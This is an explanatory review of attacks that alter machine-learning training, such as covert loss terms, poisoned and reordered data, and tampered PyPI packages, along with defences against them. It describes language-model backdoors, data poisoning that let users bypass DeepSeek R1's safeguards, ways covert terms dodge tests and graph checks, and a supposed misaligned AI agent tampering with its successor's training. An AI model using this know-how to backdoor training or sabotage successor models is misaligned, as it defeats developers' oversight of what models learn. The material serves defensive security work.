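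The theft added 19 seconds to a training task that normally took 33. A client who watched the main loss would see a slight rise in the first round and then a normal decline. Secure aggregation makes this kind of attack harder because the server receives only the combined updates of many clients and cannot read one client's weights directly.

In secure multiparty computation, several servers train a model together on data that none of them can read, because each holds only a random-looking share of every number. Many of these systems protect the data from a server that follows the rules but tries to snoop, but not from one that cheats, partly because protection against cheating makes training slower and partly because people expect cheating to be noticed.

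Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, questioned that expectation. In their attack, a cheating server can't read the data, but it can add an error of its choice to the result of a multiplication. In a simple classifier with two categories, the gradient for an input x is (p − y)x, where y is the correct label, 0 or 1, and p is the predicted probability of 1. If y is 0 and p is 0.1, x is multiplied by 0.1. If the server adds −5 to p, x is multiplied by −4.9 instead. The example then changes the weights 49 times as much and in the opposite direction, as if it were a badly mislabelled outlier. Models tend to memorise outliers, which makes it easier to infer whether they were in the training data.

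This attack compromises the training objective without any edit to the loss code. Training no longer follows the gradient of the declared objective, and nobody approved the difference.

The effect depended heavily on the data. On the Texas benchmark, the detection rate at 0.1% false positives rose from 3.0% to 76.0% for a linear model and from 0.8% to 46.6% for a neural network. On the clothing pictures from the PyTorch tutorial, the network's detection rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.3%. Accuracy fell by no more than 2 points for the clothing models but by 8 points on average for a network trained on shopping records.

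The server could also recover nearly exact training pictures by multiplying one example's gradient by 10,000 in the last batch. That gradient overwhelmed the existing weights and left a copy of the picture in their place. It also reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories, so the owners would immediately notice a problem.

Jagielski and colleagues propose protecting only the step that turns the network's scores into probabilities for the loss, using a protocol that withstands cheating. In one existing system, this step takes less than 1% of the computing time. They expect this to stop their membership attack but not every attack they describe, and they warn that an attacker might adapt. In their experiments, they used small models and simulated the servers on a single machine.

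### What differential privacy guarantees

Membership tests can only look for leaks that the tester has thought of. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. A training procedure A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If S is the set of models that lead an attacker to say "this record was in the data", the formula limits the attacker's success:

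true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If we ignore δ, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most 0.27% of members when ε is 1, and about 5.5% when ε is 4. When ε is 8, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attacker. The limit applies to every test, including one that uses secret companions.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how the optimiser handles gradients. It computes a separate gradient for each training record and shortens any that exceed a set length, a step called clipping. With a maximum length of 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The method then sums the gradients and adds enough random noise to obscure any one record's contribution.

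Clipping and noise also obscure some of what the model is supposed to learn. When Chen and Pattabiraman used tight clipping, their full attack's detection rate fell to 4.7%, but the model lost 14 points of accuracy. That test added no noise, so it gave no formal privacy guarantee, and even the highest noise level they tried was too low for a strong one. In their results, more noise increased privacy and reduced accuracy. Under DP-SGD, the attack itself lowered accuracy by a further 3.4 points on average, which might give some warning to a developer with a good baseline.

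Gong and colleagues also tested adding noise to gradients, but they did not calibrate it to a privacy guarantee. At the higher of two noise levels, their attack still recovered about 431 of 512 small pictures, but only 14 of 32 larger pictures from a dataset of faces. Adding some noise to gradients therefore does not by itself provide differential privacy.

The guarantee also covers only privacy. A model with strong differential privacy can still learn from an altered loss to slant its summaries in favour of a politician, because the slant doesn't depend on any single training record.

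The differential privacy guarantee can still hold under an altered loss, depending on which code the attacker controls. If the DP-SGD code is intact and treats a record and its companion as one example, the guarantee holds because clipping limits their combined influence. If the code treats them as two examples, the record can influence the model through both, and ε roughly doubles.

The terms that Song and colleagues used to store data in weights could do more damage. Developers can safely add the gradient of an ordinary regularisation term after clipping and noise, because the term contains no training data. If the code handled a term with hidden training data in the same way, that data would reach the weights without clipping or noise to protect it.

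If the attacker can also alter the DP-SGD code, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the declared procedure clips gradients to a length of 1 and adds noise to match, but the altered code clips them to 10 and adds the same amount of noise. Each record can now have ten times the intended influence. Software usually calculates ε from the declared settings, such as the noise level and the number of training steps, so it would still report the original value. The proof applies only to the declared procedure, so a data holder who relies on it needs evidence that this procedure ran, such as an attestation, which is a signed record that particular code ran on particular inputs.

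## How altering the loss differs from poisoning the data

Most of the altered losses described so far create extra training examples, such as photos with a pixel pattern or images of random noise. An attacker could instead put many of the same examples into the dataset itself, which is called data poisoning. The two attacks can produce the same model, but they need different access and leave different evidence.

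### Access, knowledge and evidence

Research on data poisoning usually assumes a "poison-only" attacker, who adds a small number of training examples and controls nothing else. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) make this assumption for models that check and repair software in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. Developers often train such models on public code repositories, where anyone can post an example. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead assume an attacker who can change the loss code but can't see or change the stored data.

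| | Poisoned data | Altered loss |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Examples in the dataset | Code that computes the loss |
| Access needed | A source the developer collects data from, or the private dataset | The training code, or a library it uses |
| What the attacker must know | What data the developer is likely to collect, and what the filters remove | The task, the form of the data, and how the training software calls the loss code |
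| What remains afterwards | Poisoned examples, if the developer keeps the dataset | Altered code, if the developer keeps the exact version that ran |
| Checks before and during training | Filtering the data and tracing its sources | Reviewing the code and comparing the computational graph with a trusted copy |

Either attack can also leave signs in the finished model.

A data poisoner has to limit the number of poisoned examples, because each one takes work to write, has to get past the developer's filters and might reveal the attack. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the examples that would be most effective to poison. In one test, they poisoned 0.1% of the training examples for a model that detects faulty code, using a pointless extra statement as the trigger. With randomly chosen examples, the model gave the attacker's answer to about 61% of inputs with the trigger, compared with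 57% for an unpoisoned model. With carefully chosen examples, it did so for 71%. Altered loss code doesn't have this limit, because it can add the trigger to any number of examples using the victim's computing power.

### How NIST classifies control of the code

The US standards institute NIST recognises both kinds of access in AI 100-2 (2025), its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI, which includes classifiers. One is "source code control", which means the attacker might modify the learning algorithm's code, including its random number generator or third-party libraries. NIST says attackers can use this control to create backdoors, particularly when a developer outsources training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack doesn't need outsourcing.

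For generative AI, NIST lists only four attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of outside resources such as web pages, and the ability to query the model. It leaves out control of the source code, although language models also need loss code. The omission may reflect the document's scope. NIST acknowledges that AI inherits many of the weaknesses of ordinary software supply chains, but it concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical side of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity. An altered loss belongs to both fields because an attacker inserts it like any other malicious code, but it does its damage through training.

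NIST also uses "poisoning" for any attack during training, including changes to code. The main defences it lists against backdoor poisoning involve cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger or inspecting the finished model, but none involves checking the training code.

### When the two attacks are the same

Suppose a dataset has n real examples and the altered loss code adds m synthetic ones. The code takes the average loss on each group and combines the two averages with fixed weights α₀ and α₁, which add up to 1:

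(α₀/n) × Σᵢ ℓᵢ + (α₁/m) × Σⱼ ℓ\*ⱼ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on a real example and ℓ\*ⱼ is the loss on a synthetic one. The result is a weighted average over n + m examples. If α₁ is m/(n + m), every example has weight 1/(n + m), and the altered loss equals the ordinary average loss on the enlarged dataset. For example, a covert loss with a weight of 5% has the same effect as adding about 526 poisoned reviews to 10,000 real ones.

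For other weights, an attacker can get the same result by repeating examples. In the one-weight model with real outcomes of 10 and 20, the altered code might add a synthetic outcome of 30. If the real and synthetic losses each get half the weight, the best prediction is 22.5. The ordinary loss gives the same prediction when the dataset is 10, 20, 30 and 30.

Some altered losses that create no examples can still be matched by changing the dataset. The quantile loss lowered the estimate for nine building projects from 5 million to 3 million. An attacker could get the same estimate with the ordinary absolute error by storing each project twice and adding nine invented projects with a cost of zero. The median of those 27 costs is 3 million.

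Altering the loss and poisoning the data can produce the same objective, but the training runs can still differ in detail. Altered loss code can put synthetic examples in every batch in a fixed proportion, whereas shuffling a poisoned dataset spreads them unevenly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied this spacing in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* while teaching a language model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The total number of poisoned examples mattered most, although the model needed more of them when they were packed densely into batches.

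### Where the equivalence fails

Some loss terms act directly on the model's weights. In the one-weight model, even the effect of these terms can be reproduced by changing the data. The regularisation penalty moved the best prediction from 15 to 10, and adding an outcome of 0 would have done the same, since the average of 0, 10 and 20 is 10.

This stops working once different weights can give the same predictions. An ordinary loss on examples depends on the weights only through the predictions, so two sets of weights that always predict the same thing have the same loss on any dataset. In the model that predicts the sum of its two weights, 7 and 8 give the same prediction as 20 and −5. The penalty that Song and colleagues used to store data in the signs of weights has different values for these two pairs, and no choice of training examples could make the ordinary loss differ between them.

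The equivalence also fails when the code sets the loss weights from the gradients during training, as MGDA does. In the earlier example with two adjustable numbers, MGDA cut the covert loss's weight from 0.2 to about 0.0025 once the main task was nearly learned. With 10,000 real examples, those weights correspond to 2,500 poisoned examples at first and about 25 later. Each step has an equivalent dataset, but no single dataset matches the whole run. An attacker who has to finish the dataset before training starts can't adjust it as the gradients change.

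Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the two approaches on their digit-recognition model. It learned the covert tasks more accurately with MGDA than with any of the fixed shares of poisoned examples they tried. But fixed, equal loss weights also worked well on that model, so the mathematical difference doesn't necessarily give the attacker a large practical advantage.

When companion examples are computed from private records, altering the loss and poisoning the data differ only in the access they require. Someone could get an equivalent result by storing all of Chen and Pattabiraman's noise images in the dataset and training with an ordinary loss. But an outside poisoner would need the private records to make those images, while the loss code receives the records as a normal part of training.

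### Poisoned examples that exist only during training

Code that creates poisoned examples during training fits the usual descriptions of both data poisoning and altering the loss. The poisoned examples change the model, but the attacker introduces them by changing software.

One way to classify such cases is to hold the stored data fixed and check whether the run optimises the declared function. If it doesn't, someone has compromised the objective. By this test, code that creates a second photo from a stored dog photo and labels it "hen" compromises the objective, whether it sits in the loss function or the data loader. If the dataset already contained the photo labelled "hen" and the software handled it as declared, the attack was data poisoning.

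An audit of the dataset alone can't detect altered loss code. Suppose a company trains two models on the same stored dataset, one with unaltered loss code and one with altered code. Any test of the dataset, however sensitive, must give the same result for both, and so must checking every example by hand. The altered code's poisoned examples exist in memory for one training step, and the software then discards them.

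To find the examples that taught the covert task, an auditor would have to record what the network receives during training or examine the code. Even a perfect record of where the stored data came from would only confirm that nobody had altered that data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples as part of data auditing, but this would have a similar limitation, because the examples that taught the covert task would not be among the candidates.

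Cleaning up after an attack can fail for the same reason. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, describes a common defence in which developers remove suspicious examples and retrain the model on the rest. If the altered loss code is still in place, retraining creates the backdoor again. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that some detectors compare a suspect model with one trained only on clean data, and that this second model will also have the backdoor unless it is trained with trusted code.

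### Defences that assume poison is rare

Many defences look for poisoned examples that differ statistically from the rest. NIST notes that this works better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data, and Lee and colleagues say the statistical signs become more visible as that share grows. An altered loss might create many poisoned examples during training, but these methods would miss them if they examine only the stored dataset.

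Another kind of defence limits how much any unusual example can affect the weights. It assumes that poisoned examples are outnumbered. Suppose 99 ordinary examples each have a gradient of −0.2 for some weight, and one poisoned example has a gradient of 30. The total is 10.2, so the poisoned example determines which way the weight moves. If the software clips every gradient to a maximum size of 1, the total becomes −18.8, and the ordinary examples determine the direction instead.

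Suppose altered loss code adds a covert term with a gradient of 0.5 to the loss on each of 100 ordinary examples. Each combined gradient is 0.3, which is too small to clip, and the total is 30. There are no outliers to suppress because the covert term contributes to every example's gradient.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested gradient clipping with a little added noise as a defence while fine-tuning an object recogniser. Their settings were enough to counter a backdoor created by poisoning 1% of the data, but a model trained with their altered loss still reached 99% accuracy on the covert task, and its accuracy on the main task stayed at 66%. The settings don't give a strong guarantee of differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect the defence to work better against a version of their attack that needs less computation because it alters only some of the batches.

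Developers who trust their data may not use defences against data poisoning. A hospital that collected its own scans has little reason to search them for planted examples, but it may be running training code written by strangers.

### Changing the weights, the file or the data order

An attacker can also change a model without altering the dataset or the loss code, for example by editing the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider two crude edits, setting weights to zero and adding random noise. The zeros are easy to see, and the noise makes the loss jump above the values recorded at earlier checkpoints. More careful edits, such as Song and colleagues' changes to the last binary digits of the weights, may not cause a jump.

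In a model swap, the attacker trains a malicious model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate file with it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the file changes, its checksum no longer matches. Checksums don't help against an altered loss, because the company's own training run produces the compromised model, and the company would compute the checksum from that model.

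The order of the data can matter too. For example, the software might start the one-weight model at θ = 12 and process the outcomes 10 and 20 one at a time, moving θ halfway towards each. θ goes to 11 and then 15.5 if 10 comes first, but to 16 and then 13 if 20 comes first. With steps of a tenth instead of a half, the final values are 12.62 and 12.52. The gap is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it falls from 2.5 to 0.1, and order matters less when the steps are small.

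Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used order to create a backdoor without altering a single training example. For each batch of poisoned pictures they would have liked to use, they searched the real dataset for pictures with a similar combined gradient:

minimise ‖∇L(poisoned batch) − ∇L(real batch)‖

The optimiser uses only the gradient, so a batch whose gradient closely matches that of a poisoned batch moves the weights in nearly the same way. On small photos in ten categories, the trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker could compute the victim model's loss, and 68% of the time when the attacker had to train a substitute model to estimate the gradients. With ordinary data poisoning, it worked 99% of the time. Results varied widely between runs.

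In this attack, both the dataset and the loss formula look correct when inspected. If the software uses every example once per epoch, training also covers the declared dataset in the declared proportions. If it repeats some examples and omits others, it effectively changes their weights in the objective. To notice either, a developer would need a record of which examples went into each batch, or control over how the software chooses them. An attacker could interfere with that choice through, for example, the random number generator that NIST mentions under source code control.

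### Which attack deserves priority

Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the primary threat to the integrity of advanced AI models, during both pretraining and later stages. They give most other attacks lower priority because they think these are easier to detect. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Attackers can poison training data with little access.
2. Poisoned data is hard to find.
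3. Other kinds of tampering are easier to find.

The best evidence about access comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Except for some of the smaller ones, they were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. To make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

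The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Earlier work had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

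The results for fine-tuning were similar. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Anyone can post 250 documents online, whereas changing a company's loss code requires a way into its software or a library it uses. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case of data poisoning. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it in a way that let users bypass its safeguards.

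This evidence has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an attacker would usually want something more useful. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and don't claim to have shown a complete attack. In their language-switching experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. An outside attacker also can't be sure that a developer will collect the poisoned documents.

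Data poisoning's access advantage is mostly limited to pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne say that poisoning data for later training stages usually requires an insider, because companies tend to keep that data private. Such an insider may also be able to change the loss code, so data poisoning is not obviously the easier attack for them.

Good evidence also supports the premise that poisoned data is hard to find. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker targeting a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would need to plant about 287 million tokens for enough to get through. That is only 0.00029% of the total, but it is a thousand times as much text as the attacker would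 need without the filter. Planting about 250,000 documents unnoticed would be considerably harder than planting 250.

For altered losses, the weakest premise is the one about other kinds of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne support it with the examples of zeroed and noisy weights, but training with an altered loss leaves no block of zeros. It need not cause a sudden jump in the recorded loss either, because the covert task can be part of the run from the start. They say that security tools can flag modified code, but not poisoned data, and a developer with a trusted copy can see which lines changed. But someone still has to recognise that a change is harmful, and the libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined tested only the shape of the loss. Banerjee and Aarne leave bugs introduced into training infrastructure out of their analysis, though they call such attacks "quite plausible". They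 also acknowledge that integrity is much harder to verify during training than afterwards, because the weights keep changing.

Their decision to rank data poisoning first is still reasonable for pretraining on public text, because attackers can reach the data much more easily than the loss code. This doesn't mean an altered loss is easy to detect. The loss code is probably the more urgent concern for a developer who trains on trusted private data with other people's code, such as the hospital with its own scans, since an outsider has few chances to poison the data but may be able to change a library.

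## Checking the loss code before training

Most of the code on the hospital's computer comes from people the hospital doesn't know. Its training program loads a library such as PyTorch, which loads other packages. Many of these come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish software. In Python, one package can replace another's functions, so any package the program loads could change the loss.

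### How altered code gets in

In December 2022, someone published a malicious package on PyPI under the name torchtriton. PyTorch already distributed a package with that name from its own site as part of its nightly builds, which contain its newest code. The installation program gave priority to PyPI, so Linux users who used it to install a nightly build between 25 and 30 December got the malicious version. PyTorch reported that this version sent out login keys, system details and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. Users of the stable releases were unaffected.

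Two years later, an attacker got into the build system of Ultralytics, a widely used package for training image-recognition models. The system turned source code into the package that users install, and it kept a cache of files to save time. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker targeted the cache to get malicious code into the first compromised releases, then published more with an old access token that nobody had revoked. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024) that the code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

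PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious 2026 releases of two packages, Telnyx and LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models. The attackers used an access token exposed through a compromised version of Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Once installed, the releases immediately stole passwords and files.

PyTorch Lightning, which runs the training loop for its users, was the next target. The maintainers' advisory of 30 April, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), reports code that appeared to steal credentials. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the code in version 2.6.3 ran whenever a program imported the library. Of the four attacks, this one came closest to the loss function. The attackers seem to have wanted only credentials, but they could probably have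 changed what their victims' models learned.

Published accounts of these attacks describe theft and cryptocurrency mining, and there appears to be no public case of an attacker altering a loss function in a real project. This may be because of who carries out the attacks. Banerjee and Aarne expect criminals who want money not to tamper with AI models, because stealing data or model weights pays better. A government with other aims could use the same routes.

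An altered loss would also be harder to notice than the Ultralytics compromise. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that one user complained that the package was using 100% of the processor. Training normally keeps a computer busy for hours, so somewhat slower training might not prompt a complaint.

Some people can change the code without breaking in, because open-source projects accept contributions from strangers and a company's engineers edit its code every day. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely. Junior engineers often work directly on the training software, and senior executives can often override security controls and influence the reviews that might catch them.

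Banerjee and Aarne also worry that a misaligned AI agent, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might tamper with the training of its successor. They thought the models available when they wrote probably couldn't do this, but expected that to change soon. A capable agent would have plenty of opportunities, since AI companies already use their models to write code. The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. An agent with no hidden goals can also get a loss function wrong by mistake, just as a human programmer can.

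### How carefully people look

In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that manual review was the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks. The automated tests they examined offered little help because they checked only the shape of the loss.

Those tests may be better now, but at least one gap lasted for years. The averaging error in the transformers library remained until October 2024. A test could have exposed it by splitting a batch of texts of different lengths into pieces and comparing their combined loss with the loss for the whole batch.

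Many users don't review the code either. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey from the 2022 CCS security conference in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted using external code without inspecting it. The figure describes ordinary users of machine-learning code and may not apply to a company with its own security team. Users mainly checked how well the resulting model performed, which is a poor test for an altered loss because the attacks described earlier mostly left accuracy on the main task almost unchanged.

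People who read the code may still not recognise a malicious term. Chen and Pattabiraman point out that developers often customise their loss functions and spread the calculation over several modules. Unfamiliar terms are therefore normal, and a reviewer needs to understand the mathematics to tell whether one belongs. Chen and Pattabiraman knew of no code-analysis tool that could find attacks of this kind.

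### Testing against known answers

A developer can test a loss function on an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a classifier gives the correct category a probability of 0.8 for one picture and 0.5 for another. The mean cross-entropy should be

½ × (−ln 0.8 − ln 0.5) = ½ × (0.223 + 0.693) = 0.458

If the code returns 0.916, it has added the two losses without averaging them, and if it returns −0.458, it has the wrong sign. If someone has given a covert loss 10% of the weight, and that loss is 3 on this batch, the code returns 0.9 × 0.458 + 0.1 × 3, or about 0.712.

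The test has to cover the whole calculation that produces the training loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack leaves the cross-entropy function unchanged and adds a second call to it for the covert examples, so a test of that function alone would pass.

The choice of test examples also matters. If both texts in a batch have 50 tokens, averaging the loss over tokens gives the same answer as averaging it over texts. If one text has 10 tokens and the other has 90, the answers will usually differ. A loss that penalizes overestimates of contractor A's costs more heavily will also look correct in a test that includes only contractor B.

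Developers often check that an untrained classifier with ten categories starts with a loss near ln 10, or 2.30, but this check is particularly weak at detecting a covert loss. If a model gives every category the same probability, its loss is 2.30 whatever the labels are, so the main loss, the covert loss and any weighted average of them are all 2.30. A partly trained model is better for this test because its predictions differ from one category to another.

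Many more tests become possible if someone writes a second version of the loss from the declared formula, without looking at the first. A program can then compare the two versions on thousands of random batches. Small differences from rounding are normal, but the allowed difference has to be small too. If the test accepts anything within 5%, a covert term that changes the loss by 2% will pass. Graphics processors add further variation, so it helps to run the comparison on an ordinary processor with high-precision arithmetic.

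The two versions can still share a fault. If both call the same compromised library function, they will return the same wrong answer. They may also match because both programmers misread a vague formula in the same way.

### Checking the gradient

The gradient moves the weights, so a correct loss value is not enough. A developer can check the gradient by nudging a weight in both directions and measuring how the loss changes. In the one-weight model with outcomes of 10 and 20, the loss is 33.9401 at θ = 12.01 and 34.0601 at θ = 11.99. Dividing the difference by the distance gives

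(33.9401 − 34.0601) / 0.02 = −6

which matches the gradient from backpropagation. The table shows what happens at θ = 12 with the declared loss and with two kinds of alteration. The first adds the secret penalty from earlier, (λ/2)θ² with λ = 1. The second leaves the loss value alone but changes the gradient. This is possible because PyTorch lets programmers supply their own gradient for an operation, usually to save time or memory.

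| | Loss | Gradient from backpropagation | Gradient from nudging θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared loss | 34 | −6 | −6 |
| Secret penalty | 106 | +6 | +6 |
| Correct loss, altered gradient | 34 | +6 | −6 |

With the secret penalty, the two gradients match because backpropagation correctly differentiates the wrong function. The known-answer test catches this alteration because the loss should be 34. In the last row, the loss is correct, and only the mismatch between the gradients reveals the alteration. A developer would find both alterations by nudging θ in a trusted version of the loss and comparing the resulting gradient with the one from backpropagation in the real code.

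Nudging every weight in turn would take too long for a full-size network, so the developer can shrink the network for the test or nudge all the weights at once in a random direction. With a random nudge, the change in the loss divided by the size of the nudge should match the gradient's component in that direction. Each of these checks takes only two runs, and a few different directions will expose most errors.

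### Terms that appear late in training

A test covers only the code that runs during the test. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked an ImageNet model trained from scratch, their code returned the ordinary loss until it fell below 2. An untrained classifier with 1,000 categories starts with a loss of about 6.9 (ln 1,000). A developer who tried the code for the first hundred batches would therefore see the right loss and gradient, because the code would still be minimising the declared objective and would not start the covert task until much later.

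Developers can guard against such a delay by repeating their tests from a checkpoint near the end of an earlier run. The two-picture example also helps, because its loss of 0.458 is already below 2.

Neither method is certain to work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code for detecting a flattening loss curve uses the last 100 loss values, which a test on one batch doesn't provide. Other conditions could depend on the number of training steps or on whether a particular name appears in the text.

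Since no set of tests can cover every condition, someone also has to read the code. Standard coverage tools make this easier by listing the lines that never ran during the tests. A loss function is usually short, so a reviewer can ask for an explanation of each line on the list. Some lines will have a legitimate reason for not running, because developers often phase in a loss term partway through training.

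### Comparing the computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that continues during training. It relies on the covert loss's extra forward pass, which adds operations to the computational graph. They suggest that an expert build, check, save and sign the graph for the unaltered code, and that the developers publish it with the model's code. A program then checks that the graph behind each loss value exactly matches the signed copy. Counting the loss functions in the graph would not be enough, because altered code can compute a loss without calling a loss function.

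Each graph describes only one pass, so they recommend making the comparison at every iteration. Spot checks would work against some attacks. The version of their film-review attack that took less compute altered 10% of the batches, and 50 random checks would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing every altered batch. If the code altered one batch in a thousand, that chance would rise to about 95%. In a long training run, altering one batch in a thousand could still be enough to teach a simple backdoor, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents.

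The defence rests on two assumptions:

1. The attacker can change only the loss code, which has access to the model and the data but not to the optimiser or the training settings.
2. The attacker can't tamper with the signed graph.

Digital signatures can largely secure the second assumption, but the first is harder to guarantee. Python doesn't isolate one package from another, and the code in the PyPI attacks could read files and start other programs. An attacker with that much access might interfere with the comparison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that the defence would fail if the loss code could update the model without changing the graph, though they know of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate on its main task.

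The comparison can reveal a changed constant only if the signed graph includes constants as well as operations. Changing τ in the quantile loss, for example, can lower the best estimate for the nine building projects without changing any of the operations.

Frequent changes to the code are probably the biggest practical obstacle. An uncompromised program may produce several versions of the graph, for example when it handles some inputs differently from others, and the expert has to approve all of them. Any change to the network or the loss requires a new graph and signature, and an update to PyTorch may too. Chen and Pattabiraman note that training codebases often change. A research team that tries several losses a day would get so many false alarms that people might start signing new graphs without studying them.

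The method suits a company that retrains the same model every night with the same code, because mismatches would be rare enough to investigate.

### Reviewing and signing changes

Many software teams require a second person to approve any change to the main code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend approval by several people for deploying a model, modifying a dataset or updating a data filter. They don't extend this to loss code, but the same reasoning applies. If changes to loss code also needed approval by several people, one rogue engineer or one stolen password would not be enough to alter it.

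The reviewer usually sees which lines changed, but may not realise how the changes affect the objective. Attaching test results to each proposed change would help. If someone says they have only reorganised the code, but the loss on the two-picture example has gone from 0.458 to 0.712, the reviewer knows to ask why. A reorganisation of this kind caused the reversed sign at OpenAI.

Review is less valuable when an AI agent writes the change and a copy of the same model approves it, since both may have the same flaw. Tests are also less valuable if one agent writes both the loss and the tests. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government staff use models from several companies to check each other's work, and a training team could do the same.

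Reviewers also need files they can read. PyPI advises projects not to let contributors add compiled programs or archives. It cites the compression tool xz-utils, where an attacker hid malicious code in a binary archive.

Signatures help show where an approved change came from. Developers record each change to the source code as a commit, which they can sign with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this key signed the commit and that the commit hasn't changed since. The signature can't show who used the key, so an attacker who stole it could sign a malicious commit, much as the attackers in the LiteLLM case used a real access token to publish malicious releases.

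Signed commits also wouldn't have protected Ultralytics users, because the malicious code in the first compromised releases was added during the build. Gooding reports that it was discovered after complaints about version 8.3.41, whose PyPI package differed from the source code on GitHub.

In a reproducible build, the same source code always produces an identical package, so anyone can check a package by rebuilding it and comparing checksums. In ordinary builds, details such as the build time can change the result, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has tampered with the package.

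Ultralytics also had attestations of how its releases were built and published. PyPI could tell from these and public logs that the first malicious releases had come through the project's normal build process, so investigators knew to look in the source code and the build system. The later releases had no attestations because the attacker had published them directly with the old token. An installation program that required attestations would have rejected the later releases but accepted the first ones, whose attestations were genuine.

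Package users can protect themselves by pinning their dependencies, as PyPI recommends. They list the exact version and checksum of every package, and the installer refuses anything else. Pinning would have blocked the false torchtriton package, and anyone who had pinned an earlier version of PyTorch Lightning would not have received 2.6.3. But pinning delays security fixes until someone updates the list, and that person still has to decide whether to trust the new version.

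### A bill of materials for a model

Package checksums don't identify the data, settings or starting model used in a training run. A bill of materials for an AI model lists these along with the packages. Developers usually write a model's documentation by hand, and readers have to trust it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental platform that trains models and automatically produces a signed bill of materials.

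A developer sends the platform a model, a dataset and settings such as the number of epochs. The platform then does the following:

1. It copies the files into a container, an isolated environment with its own software.
2. It trains the model with a fixed program and records the settings, the software environment and the use of computing resources.
3. It computes a hash, a kind of checksum, for the dataset, the starting model, the finished model and the logs.
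4. It signs a record of these hashes, then generates and signs the bill of materials, which refers to that record.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures. To check a dataset or model, they recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the record.

The extra work took very little time. On a computer with one consumer graphics card, Vandendriessche and colleagues measured these averages:

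| Epochs | Training (seconds) | Making the record (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.39 |
| 25 | 58.5 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 230.8 | 0.38 |

Creating the record took about 3% as long as the shortest training run and less than 0.2% as long as the longest. The runs differed in their number of epochs, which doesn't affect how much data the platform has to hash. Hashing reads every byte of a file, so it would take much longer for a language model's training text, although training would take much longer too.

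The platform protects the loss mainly by letting users run only approved programs for classification and regression (predicting a number), written with the TensorFlow library. It doesn't accept custom scripts. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose this restriction because a user who could run any code might falsify the record. A team that wanted a new loss function would have to ask the platform's operators to examine and add it.

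This makes the operators' own code the main concern. The bill of materials describes the container but doesn't yet include hashes of the training code, which Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding. Without them, someone who altered that code inside the platform might still get a validly signed record. The platform also scans its containers with Trivy, the tool whose compromise led to the LiteLLM attack, so its operators would need to pin and check their security tools as well.

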